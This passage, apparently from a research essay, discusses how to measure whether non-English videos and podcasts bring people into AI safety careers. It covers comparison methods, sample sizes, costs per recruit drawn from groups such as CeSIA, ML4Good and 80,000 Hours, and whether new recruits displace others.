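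Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, rather than to recruit only people who would otherwise never get hired. He added that Coefficient Giving, a major funder, had done several detailed reviews of MATS but hadn't published them. He thought the funder's staff might even evaluate MATS better than independent evaluators, because judging the results takes detailed knowledge of the research.

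The auditor answered that MATS could measure speed too by comparing how long fellows and rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field. Other commenters objected that outsiders can't check an unpublished review or learn from it, and that a grantmaker's job is to choose between grants, which differs from measuring what one program caused. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better, but thought it would be hard to hire one.

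The critics are right about publication, because someone deciding whether to fund a Portuguese podcast can't use a review that only another funder has read. But Kidd's point about speed also applies to media. A video that brings Jana into the field two years earlier than she would have come otherwise has had an effect, so a good test has to record when people entered as well as whether they did.

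AI Safety Camp was the only one of the 17 to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Kidd suspected it did so because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programs had less reason to. According to the assessment, the camp draws on people already interested in AI safety, so those who became much more involved afterwards "may not have needed AISC" to get into research.

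The same warning applies to videos. Camp applicants are all interested already, while a video like Ego's reaches millions of people who aren't. But the few viewers who become researchers may come mostly from the minority who were interested beforehand.

The audit quickly led ML4Good, which was not among the 17, to publish its own impact assessment and say that it would try to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

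### Why rejected applicants are the wrong comparison

The auditor recommended comparing people a program barely admitted with people it barely rejected. If ML4Good scores 140 applicants and takes the top 20, applicants 20 and 21 are probably about equally good. Eighteen months later, ML4Good could check how many people just above and just below the cutoff work in AI safety. In the full version of this method, called a regression discontinuity design, researchers plot the outcome against the application score and check for a sudden jump at the cutoff.

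Someone who had worked on ML4Good's admissions objected that the cutoff isn't always arbitrary, because a program may admit everyone who meets a fixed standard. They also said that ML4Good runs its camps mostly for the three best participants, who are far above the cutoff. The auditor replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to get into safety research without help.

MATS would be harder to study this way because mentors, rather than a single score, decide who gets in. Earlier scores only determine who can apply to the mentors. Someone just above the cutoff for that stage still has little chance of an offer, so we would learn little about the fellowship's effect by comparing people on either side of it.

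Even a perfect study of this kind would measure only the effect of the camp. Jana, in 20th place, and the applicant in 21st may both have watched the Czech video. The cutoff determined who went to the camp but didn't affect who saw the video.

To test whether a video brought people into safety research, researchers need something else that affects who comes across it, preferably something close to chance. *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) used a hurricane to study the effect of an academic conference. Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its 2012 meeting, so scheduled presenters lost their chance to present for a reason unrelated to the quality of their work. Using data on 29,000 articles, the paper estimated that presenting at the conference raised an article's chance of being cited within four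 years by five percentage points. A video maker can influence who comes across a video by choosing when to release it and in which languages.

### Comparing countries before and after a release

The simplest test uses the release date and the countries that applicants to programs such as ML4Good already give on their forms. Staff would choose one country where most people speak the video's language and a similar one where few do. They would count applications from each country for a year before the release and a year after, then subtract the change in the second country from the change in the first. They should count applications, not admissions, because places are limited.

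Suppose 60 people in France applied in the year before a French video came out and 90 applied in the year after, while applications from Spain rose from 60 to 75. The Spanish rise is the best available guess at how much French applications would have risen without the video, so the estimated effect of the video is 15 of the 30 additional applications. But with numbers this small, the 95% confidence interval, accounting only for chance, is about −18 to 48, so the video may have had no effect or may account for the whole increase.

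The 2021 estimate that half of a survey's respondents came from Rob Miles's audience used a rougher version of this method, without a second country for comparison.

The most serious weakness is that other events may bring people in at the same time. In mid-September 2026, according to a headline in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had propelled AI risk "into the public eye". On October 3, a campaign called Team Human began calling for a slowdown in AI development, with videos from creators who together have more than 300 million subscribers. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit not to be confused with CeSIA, supported the campaign. If a Polish video had come out on October 1, the campaign could also explain any rise in interest from October 3 onward.

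A comparison country helps only if its people get the same news and react in a similar way. English-language creators probably reach more people in the Netherlands than in Spain, so the choice of country could change the result. A new ML4Good camp in Lyon could also distort the comparison, because it would bring in French applicants whether or not anyone had released a video.

Researchers can check how often the method produces false alarms by repeating it with invented release dates. If the French figures often jump by 15 in months when no video came out, the jump after the real release is very weak evidence that the video brought people in.

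### Dubbing a video into some languages first

A better test would choose at random which languages get a video first. A producer who wants to dub an English video into ten languages could group them into five pairs, matching languages with similar numbers of speakers and past applicants. A coin toss for each pair would decide which language gets the video now and which gets it a year later. Programs would compare applications from the two groups over that year. News stories would still bring in applicants, but they would be no more likely to do so in the languages that got the video first.

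The method's main limitation is the number of languages. Even if the video reached millions of people, the coin toss would have produced only five comparisons. With four pairs, the dubbed language would come out ahead in all four by luck one time in 16, which is too often to meet the usual 5% standard. With five pairs, it would come out ahead in all five one time in 32, so five are barely enough, and only if the dubbed language leads in every pair. The analysis could give larger differences more weight, but five pairs would still provide limited evidence.

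Viewers may also watch the English original with automatic subtitles, which would make the effect of dubbing look smaller than it is. Some dubs will be better than others. A year may be too short, because people often take longer than that to go from a first video to an application. The producer could wait two years before releasing the second group of dubs, but that would keep a finished video from half its audience in the meantime.

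Randomizing individual people instead of languages would avoid the problem of having too few languages to compare. For example, Samin and his colleagues could have emailed a Russian video about AI risk to a random half of their 1,500 olympiad winners and sent it to the others two years later. With 750 people in each group, they would have had about an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1% to 3% in the share of people who applied.

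That would measure the effect of sending the video, including to people who never opened it, which is what someone planning such a mailing would want to know. It would probably underestimate the video's effect on complete newcomers, since some of the winners had already received books about existential risk. It also wouldn't do much to measure how many people find a video on YouTube by themselves.

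### Tracked links and codes

Tracked links are much cheaper. The video maker puts a link unique to that video in its description, and a podcast host reads out a short code for listeners to enter on the application form. The program then counts how many applicants used each link or code.

This would miss Jana, who watched the video in March and applied through a job board in October, and anyone who sees the video on a phone and later searches for the program on a laptop. It would also count people who clicked the link but were about to apply anyway. The total could therefore be higher or lower than the number of people the video brought in, and nobody could tell which from the link data alone.

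A link to a mailing list or an introductory course would record more people than a link to an application form, because viewers can use it long before they are ready to apply. If they gave their email address and agreed to a follow-up, the program could recognize them when they applied a year later. That would fix most of the problem with delayed applications, but it would not show whether they would have applied without the video.

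### Following the members of a chat group

Researchers can reach viewers while their memories are fresh through a chat group linked under a video. The moderators could ask everyone who joins where they first heard about AI risk, what they have already read about it and whether they plan to work on it. They could then contact the same people after six months, a year and two years to see how many apply to do safety research and how their plans change.

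Researchers would have to wait a long time for some outcomes. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 26 of the 42 fellows in cohort 6.0 had at least one publication after about two years, compared with 12 of the 87 in cohort 9.0 after about six months. Someone who has just joined a chat group is much further from publishing than a MATS fellow, so checking for research papers after a year would make almost any group look like a failure.

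A follow-up also needs a fair comparison group, which is difficult to find. The organizing committee of EAGxAustralia 2023, a regional effective altruism conference, surveyed attendees before the event and six months later. It also asked the same questions of people on a mailing list who had not attended. The two groups already differed before the conference. Attendees had been to an average of 5.7 effective altruism events in the previous six months, compared with 3.1 for the others, and had applied more recently for jobs at effective altruism organizations.

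To allow for these differences, the committee compared how much each group changed. Across 20 measures, including event attendance, job applications and podcast listening, it found no effect that it considered real. The only statistically significant difference was in donations, which the committee attributed largely to people who donate once a year. For most measures, it could rule out effects larger than about 20%.

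Conference attendees usually report substantial benefits when asked directly, so the contrast is a reason not to rely on the question "Did this video change your plans?" But the study had only 78 people, and about 42% of those who answered the first survey didn't answer the second. The committee also acknowledged that a conference might transform a few attendees' careers and leave the rest unchanged. If those few were 10% of attendees, the sample would have included only a handful of them. A video's effect on careers is probably concentrated in an even smaller share of its audience.

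The study cost about 4,000 Australian dollars and took about 100 hours of work, so a national AI safety group could plausibly run something similar. A busy chat group could get a fairer comparison by admitting new members in batches, in random order. For a few months, it could compare members with people still waiting, who would be just as keen. This would test the effect of the chat group rather than the video, since everyone in the queue would have seen the video.

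### Asking people who did not enter

Asking people who entered safety research how they first heard of AI risk is more informative if similar people who never entered the field are asked too. Researchers could ask 40 Czech-speaking entrants where they first heard of AI risk and whether they had seen a particular video before a certain date. For each entrant, they would ask the same questions of someone who went into other work but had studied the same subject at the same university and graduated in the same year with similar grades.

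Suppose 12 of the 40 entrants had seen the video, compared with 4 of the 40 others. The odds of having seen it would be 12 to 28 for entrants and 4 to 36 for the others, an odds ratio of nearly 4. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 13, so the video would look relevant, but how much it mattered would be very uncertain.

The comparison group has to include people who never applied, not just rejected applicants. If the video leads people to apply, rejected applicants could be as likely to have seen it as accepted ones, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

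Differences in memory could also skew the results. Someone who now works on AI safety has probably told the story of how they got into it several times, while a former classmate who works at a bank may have forgotten the same video. Researchers could show everyone a still from the video and ask about a few other popular science videos from the same month. If entrants remember all of them better, memory explains at least part of the difference in reported viewing. Researchers could also ask about a video that doesn't exist, to see how many people claim to have watched it.

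The hardest problem is accounting for people's earlier interest in AI. Matching them by degree and grades doesn't make them equally curious about it, so the invented Czech university could easily show the same result even if the video had no effect. Asking people what they were reading before the video came out would help, but only as far as they remember it. This design therefore gives weaker evidence of cause than deciding by coin toss who sees the video. However, researchers could use it now, with people who have already entered the field, instead of waiting several years.

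### How many people a test needs

Suppose a group of programs asks all applicants about their first contact and wants to know whether the share who name a source in their own language has risen from 10% to 15%. The number of people needed in each period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares before and after. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For 10% and 15%, this works out as follows:

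7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 680

So the programs would need about 680 people before and 680 after. At about 140 applicants per round, that is roughly five ML4Good rounds in each period. Only camps for speakers of the right language would count, and if ML4Good held two of those a year, the test would take five years.

MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026, enough to study its applicants as a whole with one round before and one after. But if 2% of them spoke Czech, each round would include only 44 Czech speakers, and MATS would need more than 15 rounds in each period to study that group. Pooling is the only practical option for small programs and for most individual languages.

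A larger rise, from 2% to 10%, would be much easier to detect, because it takes only about 135 people in each period, or one ML4Good round. If Ego's video had affected French applicants that much, ML4Good could have detected it by asking them about their first contact in one round before the video and one round after.

Even a clear rise in the share wouldn't prove that the video brought in additional people. Suppose 10 out of 100 applicants name a source in their own language. The share would rise to about 15% if the video led six more people to apply, but also if five people who would otherwise have named an English article named the video instead. To tell these cases apart, programs have to look at the total number of applications. Detecting a 6% increase in the total takes about 4,500 applications in each period, or more than 30 ML4Good rounds, even if nothing else changes. A randomized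 release would account for other changes, but it would still need large numbers of applications.

To pool their data, programs would have to ask the same questions and recognize when one person has applied to several of them. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database for sharing information about participants and job applicants with their consent, which could identify these repeat applicants. It would be of little use here unless the programs also recorded each applicant's first contact with the topic and the language it was in.

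## What a recruit reached this way costs and adds

A funder who can't wait five years for pooled survey data has to decide without it whether to pay for a French or Portuguese video. Some of the costs are public, so the funder can estimate how many recruits the video would need to bring in to be worth the money.

### Advice for YouTubers and places at a bootcamp

After the success of Ego's video, CeSIA wanted to pay one person to advise video makers full-time, at $18,000 for three months or $36,000 for six. For the six-month version, it forecast a 50% chance of more than 2 million views within a year of the videos' release, a 25% chance of more than 4 million and a 10% chance of more than 10 million. The mean of its forecast was 3 to 4 million views, higher than the median because a rare hit would raise the mean.

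CeSIA estimated that its advice to YouTubers costs $0.01 a view, compared with $0.04 for Kurzgesagt, an animated science channel sponsored by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The $0.01 figure uses the average forecast of views. At the median forecast of 2 million views, the cost is $0.018. CeSIA's figure is lower than Kurzgesagt's partly because it leaves out what the YouTubers spend on making their videos, whereas the Kurzgesagt money presumably pays for production.

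The adviser would need between 4 and 20 videos to reach even 2 million views, since CeSIA says popular science YouTubers typically get 100,000 to 500,000 views per video. Some of the videos would be in English, because CeSIA planned to approach both English- and French-speaking creators.

Carolina Oliveira told Gaspar that an ML4Good training bootcamp costs about €30,000 on average, or €1,500 for each of 20 participants. ML4Good has run one for €22,000 (€1,100 each). Another cost about €40,000 because ML4Good planned it for 30 people, of whom 26 came. Staff is the largest expense, followed by the venue.

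People who come through a video need the same training as everyone else, so a funder pays for the video on top of the €1,500 for training. Later steps cost more. The stipend alone for a 12-week MATS fellowship is almost $18,000.

The media add less to the cost of each recruit when they bring in more people. The table assumes that CeSIA spends $36,000, gets its median 2 million views and sends people to ML4Good, which accepts about one applicant in seven.

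| Extra entrants | Applicants needed | Views per entrant | Media cost per entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2,000,000 | $36,000 |
| 5 | 35 | 400,000 | $7,200 |
| 20 | 140 | 100,000 | $1,800 |

The media cost several times as much per person as the bootcamp if they bring in five extra entrants, and about the same if they bring in twenty. Twenty is optimistic, because the videos would have to supply as many applicants as a whole ML4Good round usually gets. The calculation counts only people who would not have entered otherwise, and it assumes that the bootcamp has room for them.

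### Borrowing an audience, building one or dubbing

Advising isn't the only option. An organization can start its own channel, pay an established creator or translate a video that already exists.

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has tried the first two. Its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million, each about 200 times the channel's total.

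The article doesn't give the prices, so we can't calculate a cost per view. CeSIA thought sponsoring a major creator directly could cost from €50,000 to more than €1 million. Still, a new organization in Poland or Brazil would probably do better to approach a popular science presenter than to build its own audience from nothing.

A new channel can succeed if it has money and an existing audience. 80,000 Hours spent about $160,000, including staff time, on its first long video about AI risk, which had 8.9 million views by the end of 2025, or roughly $0.02 a view. The second cost about $174,000 and got 2.7 million views, or roughly $0.06 a view. An English newsletter with 500,000 recipients also promoted the first video, and a Czech channel would lack that help.

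80,000 Hours has no good data on who watches its videos or whether the videos change what viewers do. It guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. That range is a hundredfold, so small differences in cost per view don't matter much.

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to put value and cost into one figure. They compared channels by "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar:

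quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the importance of the audience, with a random person set at 1. Qf is how well the video conveys its message compared with an average Rob Miles video. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear. The costs include a fair wage for creators who work unpaid, minus any income from adverts and sponsors.

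Good channels yielded 150–300 adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote existing videos would buy about 8 unadjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Mox, a coworking space in San Francisco, used a figure of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar when it proposed a fellowship for twenty video creators.

The results are sensitive to errors and judgment. In the comments on the EA Forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the video maker Michaël Trazzi said that Abramovitch had undercounted his TikTok audience tenfold. Correcting this raised Trazzi's result from 18 to 160 unadjusted minutes per dollar, even with a cost figure that he disputed. Abramovitch had also multiplied the minutes for Trazzi's YouTube interviews by 0.2 for quality, while Trazzi thought the multiplier should be 2.7. Trazzi is not neutral about his own work, but this disagreement about quality alone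 could change a channel's result more than tenfold.

The audience weight is particularly hard to set for media in other languages. Abramovitch considered using people's income relative to the world average as a rough guide, which would give the average American a 7. He and Chen thought this was too controversial. They also thought it was incomplete, because they cared more about reaching a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami. On an income scale, a student in Jakarta would count for much less than one in Boston, even if the student in Jakarta went on to start Indonesia's first AI safety group.

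Abramovitch gave Rob Miles a high audience weight because his videos appeared to have recruited people. He asked about 50 people, mostly at Mox and a social event, which AI safety YouTubers they watched. Everyone thought of Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch estimated that the videos had cost about $1 million over ten years, so they would need to have brought in about 140 people to match the table's figure of $7,200 per person. They may well have done so, but three people from a small circle in San Francisco are not enough evidence to show it.

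Dubbing would spread the cost of an expensive video over more languages. After an English video about AI risk reached 800,000 views, an AI safety group in Berlin suggested that its makers start sister channels in other languages. The group offered to help with German but thought Spanish, Hindi and perhaps Mandarin were more important. It pointed to Kurzgesagt, whose German and Spanish channels have about 2 million subscribers each, while its English channel has 24 million.

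If a Spanish dub of 80,000 Hours' first video got the same proportion of the original's views, one in twelve, it would get about 740,000. At CeSIA's $0.01 a view, the dub could cost up to $7,400 and still be as cheap per view as advising YouTubers. This seems possible since the script, filming and editing already exist, but the calculation treats subscribers as if they were views. A dub also lacks a presenter whom Spanish speakers already trust, and its links would need to lead to courses and groups they can join.

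### When a new recruit takes someone else's place

If a bootcamp has 20 places and a Czech video sends it another good applicant, that applicant may take a place that would have gone to someone else. The video then adds the difference between what the two people would contribute to safety research, which could be close to nothing.

This replacement argument is strongest for junior technical researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed what organizations had published about hiring and expected 2,000–2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Zurek doesn't break the total down by program, but even half as many would be a lot for a small field.

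The field also has trouble absorbing recruits. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research. They said that too few senior people could supervise juniors, so organizations mostly hired people who needed little supervision. The interviewees expected AI to reduce the demand for junior technical work within two to five years.

The value of this spending depends on whom the recruits displace. If all five recruits in the table displace people who are just as good, the $36,000 adds nobody. If four do and the fifth is much better than the person she displaces, the $36,000 pays for that one improvement. More applications also mean more work for staff, who already have little time to read each one.

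But Zurek found, in research not yet published, that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. An applicant who meets the standard at one of those programs fills an empty place. Someone who loses a place at one program may also get into another, which would reduce the loss to the field.

### Who might add more than a replacement

Even when the number of places is fixed, a larger applicant pool lets programs choose better people. The gain is modest if the new applicants resemble the old ones. Suppose applicants' abilities follow a bell curve and ML4Good can identify the best 20 perfectly. If 20 new applicants join the usual 140, the average ability of those selected rises by only about 0.07 standard deviations. If the pool doubles to 280, the average rises by about 0.33, a noticeable gain. Real selection is much less accurate, so the actual gains would be smaller.

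A new audience could produce better results than that if it included unusually strong people who had never heard of the field. ML4Good's difficulty in reaching people outside its circle suggests that such people may exist, but BlueDot's low acceptance rate for applicants from Rational Animations suggests that videos for a general audience don't reliably reach them. A channel for mathematicians would probably work better.

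Experienced researchers and managers would ease the shortage of supervision. Zurek notes that people can manage research well without being great researchers, so the search can include managers from other technical fields. Some evidence suggests that online video reaches people old enough to have this experience. Trazzi reports that 61% of his TikTok audience is over 35 and that more than half live in high-income countries. His clips are in English, though, and he doesn't know how many of those viewers have supervised a researcher.

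The case for recruiting policy staff this way depends more on language and country. According to Zurek, governance jobs often require people to live in a particular capital, and some also require citizenship or a security clearance. If a German ministry hires only Germans, German media can reach people who are eligible and already know how the ministry works. Zurek also found that some governance fellowships left places empty despite plenty of applications, which might mean they struggle to find suitable people.

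Teichman's interviewees also wanted policy staff with direct government experience, although he spoke to fewer people about governance than about technical work. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* who had experience engaging non-technical people argued that more visual and entertaining material could reach talent in media and government. The suggestion is reasonable, but it comes from one person and isn't backed by a count of people recruited this way.

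The replacement argument applies least to people who build a field in their own country, because they create places for others, as Avalos and Gelvez did in Colombia. Zurek reports that organizations struggle to find people for this work and that few programs train them. A commenter objected that environmental, labor and religious movements are full of experienced organizers, so AI safety organizations may be looking in the wrong places. If so, national-language media that reach those movements could be more useful than another video for programmers.

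There is fairly good evidence, at least from the people who do the hiring, that mentors, policy staff and organizers are in short supply. The claim that videos or podcasts in languages other than English would fill these gaps has weaker support. Nobody has published even a rough count of people who entered these roles through such media.

### Public awareness as a separate aim

Most of these media, like the videos CeSIA advises on, aim to inform the public, so they can succeed even if they bring in few researchers. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* describes the organization's work as helping people understand the risks of superintelligence and briefing lawmakers. ControlAI plans to work in every G7 country, which would take it into France, Germany, Italy and Japan.

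ControlAI counts more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers in 2025 and more than 110 British lawmakers who support its campaign. Public emails seem to account for less than a tenth of those supporters. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that over 10,000 emails from British subscribers led 5–10 parliamentarians to sign ControlAI's statement. Even this shows that awareness work can have measurable results unrelated to recruitment.

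Some video makers want to raise public awareness as well as attract talent. Trazzi, who now organizes protests as Stop The AI Race, has described both as benefits. He also thinks videos can reach people indirectly, when a viewer tells a friend about one. The friend might become a researcher or vote differently, and neither would appear in the channel's statistics.

The cost of recruitment therefore depends on how much a funder values public awareness. If informing the public justifies half of the $36,000 for CeSIA's videos, the other $18,000 is the cost of recruitment, or $3,600 per person if five people enter safety research. If the awareness is worth the full $36,000, any recruits cost only their training. A funder who cares only about getting people into research should count the whole $36,000 as a recruitment cost.
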